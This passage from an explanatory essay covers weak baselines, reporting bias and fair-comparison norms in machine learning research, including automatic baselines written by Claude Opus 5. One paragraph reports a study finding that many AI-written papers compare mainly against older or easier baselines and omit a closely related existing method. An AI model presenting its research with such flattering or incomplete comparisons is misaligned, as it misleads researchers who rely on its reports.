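To see how much the low scores matter, Ritzert compared them with the best score any method had reached on the same dataset. Suppose a paper reports 70% accuracy for a baseline, another paper got 76% from the same baseline, and the record is 80%. Using the better score reduces the baseline's distance from the record from 10 points to 4, a cut of 60%. The cut was at least half in 38.5% of cases, and in 75% of cases on a benchmark that tests whether networks can use links between distant items. On one dataset in that benchmark, the record now belongs to a simple graph network whose original low score had made newer Transformer designs look better than they were.

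The method may overcount weak baselines. Two papers may use the same name for slightly different networks, or test them in slightly different ways. Ritzert did not correct for running thousands of statistical tests. The best score in the literature is also the best of many attempts, which is an advantage like having a larger tuning budget, so a team that runs a baseline properly may still fall short of it.

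Other errors have the opposite effect, because the program missed many results. On ten papers that Ritzert checked by hand, 99.2% of the results it extracted were correct, but it found only 63.9% of the results it should have. Some of the missing results will be better baseline scores, which would have made more papers fail. The finding that low baseline scores are widespread seems reliable, but the exact percentages do not.

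Ritzert also looked at plain feedforward networks, which receive each item's own features but not its links. On Cornell, a small dataset of linked university web pages, the best plain network in the literature beat every graph method in 57.3% of the papers that used the dataset. He found similar results on Texas, Wisconsin and Actor. This comparison uses the best plain network from any year, so researchers could not always have known about it when they published. The results therefore count more against the datasets, as tests of whether a design uses links well, than against the papers. Yet among 2025 conference papers that used any of five common groups of datasets, 42.4% used the group that includes Cornell.

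### New models in leading journals

Reviewing papers and old scores can reveal a weak baseline only if a stronger one already exists. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, had an AI model build new baselines for 36 prediction tasks, such as predicting how well a compound dissolves or how tightly a drug binds to a protein. These came from articles that introduced deep learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals between January 2024 and September 2026. The tasks are not a random sample, because Ellington and colleagues kept the first complete set they found that covered eight scientific fields and could use only studies with public data.

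They define *simple baseline strength* as the share of the published network's gain that a simple baseline recovers:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{M_{\text{baseline}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{network}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}$$

Each $M$ is a score on the same test. The trivial predictor always gives the same answer, such as the average of the training data, or follows a fixed rule. On the task about dissolving compounds, the trivial predictor has an error of 1.10 and the published network has an error of 0.95. A simple model with an error of 1.00 would recover 0.10 of the 0.15 gain, so its strength would be 0.67. A strength of 1 or more means the simple model did at least as well as the network.

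For each task, the AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote one program without internet access, pretrained networks or a graphics processor. The program could run for at most 30 minutes. The researchers repeated this five times per task and took the median. The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the automatic baseline matched or beat the published network.

A baseline with a strength of 95.5% can still have a much larger error than the network. On one task, predicting the energy of clusters of metal atoms, the trivial predictor has an error of 913 units and the published network has an error of 41. A baseline with an error of 80 would have a strength of 95.5%, though its error is almost twice the network's. The number of tasks on which the baseline matched or beat the network, 12, is easier to interpret than the median strength.

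Ellington and colleagues did not grade the baselines in the original articles, so even those 12 can't be read as a count of weak baselines. Some of the articles may have included a strong baseline, or made a different contribution, such as explaining a biological process. The automatic baselines were also not always simple. The instructions called for a reasonable model, and 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used a neural network library.

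The AI also had more information than an ordinary competitor would. In at least 23 of the 36 tasks, the documentation it read included the published network's score. The score did not reveal the test answers, and an audit found no program that used it. Ellington and colleagues also tested the AI on nine tasks, four of them from the main set, without that documentation and with the scores masked in the articles. The median strength was 0.88 when the AI received the full article and 0.82 when it received none of the article's text, so it could do well without a target score. It is harder to rule out that the model might have seen some of the datasets or articles during its training.

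On six tasks, the strength was below 0.5. Two involved predicting molecular energies, and the others concerned catalysts, DNA binding, mutations that change gene activity, and the location of proteins in cells. In all six, the input was a raw sequence, a structure or a set of atomic coordinates instead of a table of measurements. A specialised design may matter more for such data, but the baselines did well on several other tasks with the same kinds of input. The low strengths could also reflect poor attempts, since at least one of the five programs failed on each of the six tasks. When a simple baseline does badly after a 30-minute run, that is only weak evidence for the published network's advantage.

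#### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

Specialists have made such comparisons by hand in biology. Biologists can turn genes up or down in a cell and measure how the activity of all the other genes responds. Testing every pair of genes would take too many experiments, so several teams have built large networks to predict the results. Teams first train some of these networks on measurements from millions of cells.

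Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep learning models on perturbations of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half. The simplest serious baseline added up the effects of the two single genes. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline, even though it used no data on pairs.

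The researchers tested the networks that could make predictions for single genes absent from the training data. None consistently beat a linear model, or even a baseline that always predicts the average response in the training data. The researchers also asked the networks' developers to check their code, which makes it less likely that the networks did poorly because they were run incorrectly.

The original papers had included baselines, but some were easy to beat. One was a network that its developers had not designed for unseen genes. Another was a linear model that apparently predicted no change for any unseen gene because of how the team had set it up.

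Other groups reached similar results. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) beat the leading networks with a simple method of their own. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), the training average's predictions had a correlation of 0.267 with the actual changes, compared with 0.076 and 0.103 for two versions of GEARS, one of the seven networks.

The question is still open, however. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on some newer metrics. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) compares eight methods on six datasets and shows that the choice of metric can decide which one ranks best. When the metric was precision, changing only the number of genes counted changed the best method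 in 86.7% of the tests. With three other metrics, the best method changed in at most a third of them.

### How weak baselines become a false trend

A weak baseline misleads the readers of one paper, but *reporting bias* can mislead a whole field. Reporting bias occurs when researchers publish or emphasise favourable results more often than unfavourable ones, so that published papers differ systematically from the studies carried out. A team may not write up a failed experiment, a journal may reject it, or a paper may give the running time only for the equation on which the network was fastest.

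McGreivy and Hakim looked for signs of reporting bias in fluid simulation research. Of 400 papers that cite one well-known article, 232 had abstracts that mention experimental results. The results were all positive in 220 of these abstracts (94.8%), mixed in 12, and all negative in none. This fits reporting bias but doesn't prove it, since researchers naturally keep improving a method until it works.

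McGreivy and Hakim also collected 60 papers about *physics-informed neural networks*, which learn to satisfy an equation directly. Specialists know that these networks are far slower than standard solvers on ordinary simulations. If researchers reported speed regardless of the result, they would mention it about equally often in these papers and in the 76 whose networks had supposedly outperformed standard solvers. But 61 of those 76 papers compared speeds in the abstract, while only 5 of the 60 did, and only 7 of the 60 made the comparison anywhere in the paper. Some of these omissions may be innocent, because researchers seldom repeat what their colleagues already know, but a newcomer who reads the abstracts still gets the wrong impression.

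Treating the two groups as one field of 136 papers shows how misleading abstracts can be. The abstracts report 66 speed comparisons, and the network wins 61 of them, or 92%. If every team had reported its result, the networks would have won 76 of 136, or 56%. If stronger solvers then reversed 70% of the 60 wins against weak baselines, the proportion reversed in the ten re-runs, 34 wins would remain, or 25%. The last figure is a rough guess because the re-runs were not typical papers, and the real field doesn't contain the two groups in these proportions. Even so, the example shows that the two problems reinforce each other, because weak baselines turn losses into wins and reporting bias hides many of the losses that remain.

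A field can appear to progress even when no design is better than another. Suppose 100 teams each invent a network that is exactly as good as the baseline, and chance makes the measured margins vary with a standard deviation of one point. A team publishes only if its network wins by more than one point. With properly tuned baselines, about 16 teams publish, and their average margin is 1.5 points. With poorly tuned baselines that score one point too low, about 50 teams publish, and their average margin is 1.8 points. In this second case, the average margin across all 100 results, published or not, is one point, all of it due to the poor tuning.

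Suppose the next group of teams takes one of the published networks as its baseline and again reports that network's score one point too low. They too will publish gains of about 1.8 points. After five rounds, the published gains add up to about 9 points, although no network is better than the first baseline.

In recommender systems, the neural method CVAE found 7.7% of users' articles, compared with 5.4% for an earlier neural method, CDL. A paper that compared only these two would correctly report progress, but a simple method found 18.4%. Another neural method, NCF, became a standard baseline in later papers, although simple methods beat it on one dataset and the linear model SLIM beat it on the other. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call the result "phantom progress".

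Plotting scores over time, rather than adding up the improvements papers report, can reveal a false trend of progress. Yang and colleagues did this for search engines and found that scores stayed flat for over a decade although paper after paper reported an improvement. The method requires a test that stays the same for years, which many fields lack.

McGreivy and Hakim attribute the bias partly to good intentions, since researchers who want to find a use for neural networks in science are less interested in reporting where they are useless. Positive results are also easier to publish and better for a career. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that many of the AI-written papers it examined also compare mainly with older or easier baselines and miss the most relevant recent method. One, about cleaning data, presented a method that closely resembled an existing one it neither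 cited nor tested.

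## Rules for a fair comparison and how they developed

### Neutral comparison studies

In 2012, Boulesteix and Eugster of the University of Munich described another suspicious pattern of results in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*. Over twelve years, hundreds of papers had proposed new ways to classify patients from measurements of gene activity, and almost all reported beating the existing methods. Boulesteix and Eugster concluded that the comparisons were flawed.

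Part of their explanation is that the inventors of a method choose datasets on which it wins and keep adjusting it to those datasets during development. Another part is that researchers tend to accept the result when a bug makes a competing method score slightly worse than it should, but would search for the bug if their own method did that badly. These habits can bias a comparison even if nobody cheats.

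Their remedy was the *neutral comparison study*, which has to meet three conditions. The comparison is the main purpose of the article, so it doesn't introduce a promising new method. The researchers are reasonably neutral, which rules out someone who published one of the methods six months earlier. And they choose the methods, datasets and scores by a rational procedure they can state.

Several of the best-known re-comparisons don't fully meet the conditions for a fair comparison because the researchers had a stake in the results. Two of the researchers who re-tested DiffDock work for the maker of a competing docking program, and Brigato and colleagues introduce their own model, iPatch, in their forecasting study. Failing one condition doesn't make the results wrong, but it helps readers see where to look for bias.

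Boulesteix and Eugster advise against using a paper about a new method to compare the older methods in it, because the older methods probably got little attention and may all have scored below their best. The advice applies even though the paper's researchers had no stake in how the older methods ranked.

In 2012 few journals welcomed neutral studies. Boulesteix and Eugster wrote that it was as if medical journals published small early trials of new drugs but refused the large late ones. They also admitted that neutral studies have limits. Most include 10 to 15 datasets at most, which is probably too few when rankings vary so much between datasets. These studies also run every method in the same standardised way, which a good analyst would not do.

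### The critiques of 2018

The complaint became prominent in neural network research in 2018. At the ICLR conference that year, Sculley and colleagues argued that experimental rigour had not kept pace with reported advances, and that the publishing culture rewarded "wins" over knowledge.

Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, applied this to search engines. He took two recent papers that tested neural ranking models on the Robust04 collection, left them unnamed, and tuned the 2004 method RM3 by trying a grid of settings. He tuned it in two ways, so its score is a range. The figures are average precision, and higher is better:

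| | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Best baseline in the paper | 0.287 | 0.250 |
| Best new neural model | 0.297 | 0.272 |
| RM3, tuned by Lin | 0.295 to 0.297 | 0.296 to 0.299 |

The first paper's gain mostly disappears. The second paper described its baselines as "very strong", but none of its neural models comes close to the tuned RM3. Lin chose these two papers as examples and says they don't show how common the problem is. He also notes that the second paper's main experiments used a different collection.

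Lin suspected that the cause was mostly tuning effort. Tuning a baseline carefully shrinks the new method's advantage, so even honest researchers have an incentive not to do it. Programs that implement a method under the same name can also differ. Lin cites a comparison of four search systems that all claimed to implement the same standard formula, BM25, but differed substantially in how well they ranked documents. He proposed that researchers share one well-maintained toolkit and a common leaderboard, so that everyone knows which baselines to beat.

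Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticised papers that fail to identify where their gains come from. A team that changes five things at once and runs no ablation seems to have done a lot of work, but it has skipped the experiments that would show which change mattered. Lipton and Steinhardt partly blamed peer review, because reviewers reward technical novelty and careful tuning doesn't look novel. Their main example was Melis and colleagues' finding that a well-tuned LSTM beat newer designs.

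Lipton and Steinhardt do not require ablation, which they consider neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method and which sometimes takes too much computation. Robustness checks or a close study of a model's errors can also explain why a method works.

At the end of 2018, a one-day NIPS workshop, *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning* (2018), aimed to compile a record of practices that the field should no longer accept. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS*, had checked 121 papers from the previous year's conference that proposed new prediction methods. Only 55% compared the method with a state-of-the-art baseline, 32% gave confidence intervals, and 3% formally compared the new method with its baselines. The review checked only whether a paper reported a baseline, so a badly tuned one would have counted.

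### Checklists

Conferences responded with checklists for authors. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) reports that about half of the papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce them. In 2019 the conference introduced a reproducibility checklist, and the share rose above 75%, although providing code remained optional. Some of the rise might have happened anyway, but such a large jump in one year suggests the checklist helped.

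Releasing code makes a comparison much easier for others to re-run, but it doesn't make the comparison fair. If a team runs its baseline once with default settings, others can use the released code to reproduce the result, but the baseline is still weak.

REFORMS is a 32-item checklist that 19 researchers from several disciplines drew up by consensus. In item 5f, authors justify that they compared their model with appropriate baselines. According to the guidance, they should also explain how they trained and optimised those baselines, because a baseline chosen less thoroughly than the new model may be weak. Other items cover hyperparameter tuning, uncertainty estimates and statistical tests.

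Kapoor and colleagues wrote REFORMS for scientists who use machine learning to support a claim about the world, such as how predictable people's lives are. They exclude the typical NeurIPS paper about a new method, though they say parts of the checklist could be useful there. Item 5f would have suited the aftershock study, but it requires only a justification, and the Coulomb criterion was easy to justify as the field's standard method. A referee would still have needed to know that a simpler stress measure did as well as the network.

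### Baseline nerfing and baseline hacking

Two names for the practice, *baseline nerfing* and *baseline hacking*, have since come into use. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) includes both in its list of 44 ways researchers can inflate results without outright fraud. Baseline nerfing means picking a competitive baseline but optimising it less than the new model. Baseline hacking means seeking out a weak or old baseline. The electricity team that tried sixty settings for its own network and one for the standard network was doing baseline nerfing. Leaving out the best available forecaster and comparing its network with a 2015 model would have been baseline hacking.

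Their examples include company announcements. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-4, although the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was available. At the launch of Gemini, Google compared its model's score from a majority vote over 32 answers with a GPT-4 Turbo score from an ordinary prompt with five worked examples. Leech and colleagues call this second practice *runtime nerfing*, because the unfairness comes from how the models were run during the test, not from their training.

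Leech and colleagues class nerfing as plausibly accidental and hacking as deliberate. Their judgment of hacking seems too harsh. Boulesteix and Eugster thought researchers could leave out the best competitors without realizing it, and a newcomer to a field may not know them. The names are more useful as descriptions of what happened to the baseline than as accusations. Leech and colleagues don't estimate how often any of these practices occurs.

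### Taking the comparison away from the inventor

A third party can instead fix the conditions in advance. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) did this in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* for training algorithms, which adjust a network's parameters during training. Researchers had published well over a hundred of these algorithms and claimed significant benefits for each, but most practitioners used hardly any of them. Dahl and colleagues saw a conflict of interest, because the main evidence for an algorithm is the paper that introduces it, and its inventors choose and run the baselines.

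Their benchmark, AlgoPerf, holds the architecture fixed and varies the training, the reverse of the usual architecture comparison. It has eight *workloads*, each a combination of a dataset, a network and a target error. The tasks include translating text, recognising speech and reconstructing medical scans. Every entry runs on the same hardware, and its score depends on how quickly it reaches the targets. Dahl and colleagues also prepared 24 altered versions of the workloads to catch algorithms that suit only the original eight.

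The external ruleset gives every entry the same limited amount of tuning and requires its developers to specify the ranges of settings to search. Under the self-tuning ruleset, the algorithm has to find its own settings. An algorithm that is hard to tune therefore scores lower, which is fair because users would have the same trouble.

Dahl and colleagues tested eight popular optimizers as baseline entries. Those that adapt the step size for each parameter scored higher than those that don't, in large part because it was difficult to build good search ranges for the non-adaptive ones. The researchers conclude that one can compare only particular instances of algorithms with particular search ranges, not whole families. The same must be true of architectures. An experiment can show that one Transformer, searched over certain ranges, beat one recurrent network, searched over others, but not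 that Transformers beat recurrent networks in general.

Shared tasks can go further by hiding the test data from developers. In Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues' *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, models forecast two chaotic mathematical systems and sea surface temperature. Each model gets twelve scores, for tasks such as short forecasts, long forecasts and learning from noisy or scarce data. The competition site shows how many times each team has submitted, because a team that submits a hundred versions and keeps the best is tuning on the test data even if it never sees them. Wyder and colleagues also supply 18 tuned models, so entrants don't have to build the baselines.

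A hidden test set prevents some kinds of cheating but doesn't make the entries comparable in other respects. One team may have tuned its system for a year and another for a weekend. The ranking shows which complete system works best, which may be all a user needs to know, but it is weak evidence about which design is better.

### The forecasting model card

In forecasting, Moretti and colleagues proposed a standard form that authors would fill in for every model. Authors would give the length of the input window, whether the model can forecast a series that was absent from training, and how it handles missing values. They would also list every extra input and rescaling step, and state which parameters all series share and which belong to a single series. The remaining fields cover how the model processes time, whether and how it combines different series, and how the computing resources needed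 for each grow.

The form comes with stricter rules for the experiments. All models in a comparison must receive the same input data, and a team that proposes a new component must keep everything else fixed while testing it. New results may be combined with published ones only if the set-ups are identical, which would eliminate most copied baselines.

Moretti and colleagues argue that even a fair contest between complete systems is not enough, because a ranking without an explanation is brittle and gives the next researcher little to build on. They concede that ranking complete systems makes sense when the parts are hard to separate. Such competitions have served machine learning well, including ImageNet for images and CASP for predicting the shapes of proteins. For someone designing a new network, Moretti and colleagues are right, but a utility that only wants the lowest error can reasonably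 ignore which part of the system produced it.

The card has no field for the tuning budget, the number of seeds or the training recipe, so two models with matching cards could have received very different amounts of effort.

### Refutations, and claims that match the evidence

A fair re-comparison has little effect if nobody reads it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, point out that the largest conferences have no regular way to correct a paper after accepting it. In one of their examples, the developers of a new optimizer had compared it with an improperly tuned baseline. The researcher who discovered this thought the field would not value a paper about it, and described the finding only on Twitter. In another example, a paper on private training data won an award at the ICML conference in 2022,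 and critics later showed that a standard, widely used method dominated its technique.

They think better reviewing wouldn't solve this. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, and reviewers have a few weeks, while proving that a result is flawed often takes much longer. They propose a track with its own peer review, in which the researchers being criticized take part. They admit that their anecdotes probably have two sides. A critic can also weaken the method they criticize, so a refutation needs the same scrutiny as the original.

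Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal as a position paper at NeurIPS 2025, and the conference adopted something close to it for 2026. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started in 2018 as a small community experiment, has become an official track, the first time it has been part of a major machine learning conference. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment and limits presentations to the conference's Sydney site.

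This is less than Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. They deliberately avoided the word "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and technically correct while the conclusion drawn from it is misleading. A win over a weak baseline is such a result. Two smaller conferences, in fields with a history of the problem, come closer to what they wanted. For recommender systems, RecSys' *Second Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites studies that test earlier work against alternative baselines. For search engines, ECIR's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* asks for re-tests but rejects those by the original authors, a rule similar to Boulesteix and Eugster's condition of neutrality.

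The newest proposal concerns the wording of claims. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, found that often more than 30% of papers at major conferences claim state-of-the-art performance in their abstracts, usually on the basis of a better average score. Oh applies three further checks to each pair of models. The model with the better average should win on more than 60% of the datasets, its average lead should exceed 0.2 standard deviations of the lead across datasets, and reversing the order should require removing more than 20% of the datasets.

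These invented errors show how an average can pass for a broad victory:

| Dataset | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| D | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The new network cuts the average error by 5%, and its lead of about 0.35 standard deviations is large enough to pass. But it has lower error on only two of the five datasets, and removing dataset E alone puts the old network ahead on average. "Lowest average error on these five datasets" would be an accurate claim, and Oh recommends wording of that kind.

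Oh ran the checks on pairs of top models from ten public leaderboards. The share of pairs that failed at least one check ranged from 39%, on a test of language models' knowledge, to 75%, on a forecasting benchmark scored by squared error. Scoring the forecasting benchmark by absolute error instead lowered the share to 62%, because squaring lets a single odd dataset dominate the average. Frequent failures are unsurprising because many of these pairs perform almost equally well, but claims of first place usually involve such close pairs. The checks can't detect a weak baseline, because a network that beats a badly tuned competitor by a wide margin on every dataset passes all three.

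Oh expects little from individual authors, because those who write modestly compete with others who don't. Oh wants conferences to put the question in their reviewing guidelines instead, and thinks existing checklists have focused on whether others can repeat a result and neglected whether the comparison supports the claim.

### A protocol

Put together, these norms give the electricity team a procedure for testing its new network against the standard one.

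1. List what each network receives: the look-back window, the calendar, the temperature forecast, any parameters that belong to one series, and all the training data, including any used for pretraining.

2. Give the standard network every input that the new one has, and let the validation data decide whether it uses them. If it cannot accept an input, say so, and claim only that the new design and the input work in combination.

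3. Change only the architecture. Both networks get the same data split, the same data augmentation and the same target to minimise. If the new network came with a new training recipe, train the standard network with that recipe as well.

4. Give both the same tuning budget, say sixty settings each, chosen by the same search method. Publish the ranges searched. Check that the standard network at least matches its best published score on the same data, since a lower score usually means a mistake.

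5. Fix the chosen settings and train each network again with several seeds. Only now open the test year.

6. Estimate the difference and its uncertainty. Suppose that with five seeds the standard network averages 3.70 megawatts of error and the new one 3.60, and that each varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.08. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.02 to 0.22, so the new design may be no better. With ten seeds and the same averages it would run from about 0.02 to 0.18.

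7. Report what it all cost: parameters, arithmetic, running time, the hardware, and the number of training runs, including the failed ones.

The interval in the sixth step covers only random variation between training runs. Another test year, with a milder winter, could still reverse the ranking, and more seeds would not reveal this. The team would need to test on other years or other towns. Kapoor and colleagues prefer a statement of uncertainty to a significance test alone. In this example, reporting only "not significant" would hide that the gain could be as large as 0.22.

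To separate the effect of the temperature from that of the design, the team needs to test four combinations of the two. Trying sixty settings for each combination, then running the best setting for each five more times, takes 260 training runs. If a run takes an hour, one machine needs about eleven days. If a run takes a month on a thousand processors, as it can for a language model, nobody will do all 260, and the team has to tune small models and hope that the ranking holds at full size.

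### What to match: size, arithmetic or time

The size of a network can be measured in several ways, including by its parameters and by the arithmetic it does. A network that passes its input through one two-layer block six times has the parameters of a two-layer network but does the arithmetic of a twelve-layer one. ARC Prize faced this problem when it compared the Hierarchical Reasoning Model with a Transformer that had the same number of parameters.

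Researchers who match parameter counts can point out that the count is easy to check, doesn't depend on the machine, and determines how much memory the model needs, but it is also easy to abuse. Leech and colleagues note that Google's Gemma-7B has 8.54 billion parameters, and that a team can stay under a size limit by moving parameters into the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each word.

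Matching networks by arithmetic operations instead of parameter count is fairer to networks that reuse their parameters, and it reflects the cost of training more closely. But two networks with equal operation counts can differ greatly in speed. A recurrent network has to finish one step before it starts the next, while a Transformer processes all the steps of a training sequence at once.

Dahl and colleagues match time on fixed hardware, because time is what users wait and pay for. But this favors operations that current chips and software libraries already run well. A new operation with a first-draft implementation will look slow even if a better program could make it fast.

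The choice of comparison should depend on how the claim is worded. A claim that a model is "better for its memory" should be tested with equal parameters, and a claim that it is "cheaper to train" with equal time on named hardware. The safest evidence for a general claim about a design is a comparison at several amounts of arithmetic, as in the *ArchSpace* protocol. Moretti and colleagues' charts of forecasting error also show training time and memory, which take little extra work to report.

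### Identical settings or each model's best

Researchers also disagree about whether to give every model the same settings or give each one the settings that suit it best, as in the argument over the look-back window in forecasting.

Identical settings take little effort, are easy to check, and stop a researcher from adjusting the settings to favour one side. But they were usually chosen for a particular model and may favour it. Leech and colleagues give the example of prompts for language models. The best prompt differs between models, so using one prompt for all of them can be unfair, but letting the prompts differ gives researchers a new way to favour their own model while appearing even-handed. Boulesteix and Eugster suggest a third option, running each method with the settings its users normally choose. This measures what an ordinary user would get, though it penalises methods too new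 to have usual settings.

Comparing each network at its best settings, found with a common tuning budget, seems the strongest rule for a claim about designs, provided that the search ranges are public. Leech and colleagues say researchers must tune baselines and their own method a "similar amount", but admit that it is hard to say what this means in practice. Equal numbers of trials still favour the network that the team knows better, so a search range proposed by the baseline's own developers would help more than extra trials.

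### Whether strong baselines ask too much

Strong baselines are hard to build. Dahl and colleagues needed tens of thousands of tuning trials for theirs, more than a university group could afford. In a discussion of Hal Daumé's essay on the subject, one researcher said that few people could build a translation baseline as good as the best company's. If reviewers demand such baselines, they leave the field to large laboratories.

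The other worry is that strict comparisons could discourage new ideas, since a new approach often starts out worse than an old one that people have refined for a decade. Lin accepts this argument. In the 1990s researchers introduced a new family of ranking methods for search engines. At first nobody could tell whether these methods were better than earlier ones, but they opened up new ways of thinking about the problem. Oh makes a related point that reviewers who routinely write "add more baselines" push authors to chase a narrow first place instead of explaining what their idea contributes.

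A paper whose method beats only a weak baseline does not show whether its idea works, and this harms the researchers who build on it. Schaeffer and colleagues think junior researchers suffer most, because they are the least able to tell which results are sound.

Lin's compromise is a good one. He would not object if researchers admitted that their method fell short of the state of the art and presented their paper as offering insight instead. Researchers should therefore need a strong baseline to claim that their method is better, but not to publish. Baselines are also becoming easier to produce. Lin's toolkit produces a reasonable search baseline from a few copied commands, Wyder and colleagues supply tuned models, and AI systems can now write serviceable simple baselines for many scientific tasks.

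### A gain over a strong baseline may not carry over

Daumé thinks that a method which improves a strong system will often improve a weaker one less, although reviewers who ask for a strong baseline usually assume the opposite. His example is a neural translation model that Devlin and colleagues added to a very strong system. It raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, by about 6 points. Other groups then added the model to their own systems and gained 1 or 2 points, though Daumé knew these figures only from hearsay. He did not doubt the original result.

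In an invented example, system A makes 20 errors in a test, 15 in word order and 5 in vocabulary. System B makes 30, with 6 in word order and 24 in vocabulary. A new component that corrects two thirds of word-order errors removes 10 errors from A and only 4 from B. The better system gains more because most of its errors are the kind that the component fixes.

Lin describes the opposite failure. Studies of search engines found that techniques which improve a weak baseline often do little for a strong one, and sometimes make it worse. Both failures are possible because a gain depends on which errors the baseline still makes, and a single score doesn't show that. One of Daumé's readers replied that weak systems are still generally easier to improve, so reviewers are right to ask for strong ones. Daumé's argument is consistent with this, since he would keep strong baselines to isolate what a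 new idea does. To claim that a component helps translation systems in general, a team has to add it to several systems that fail in different ways.
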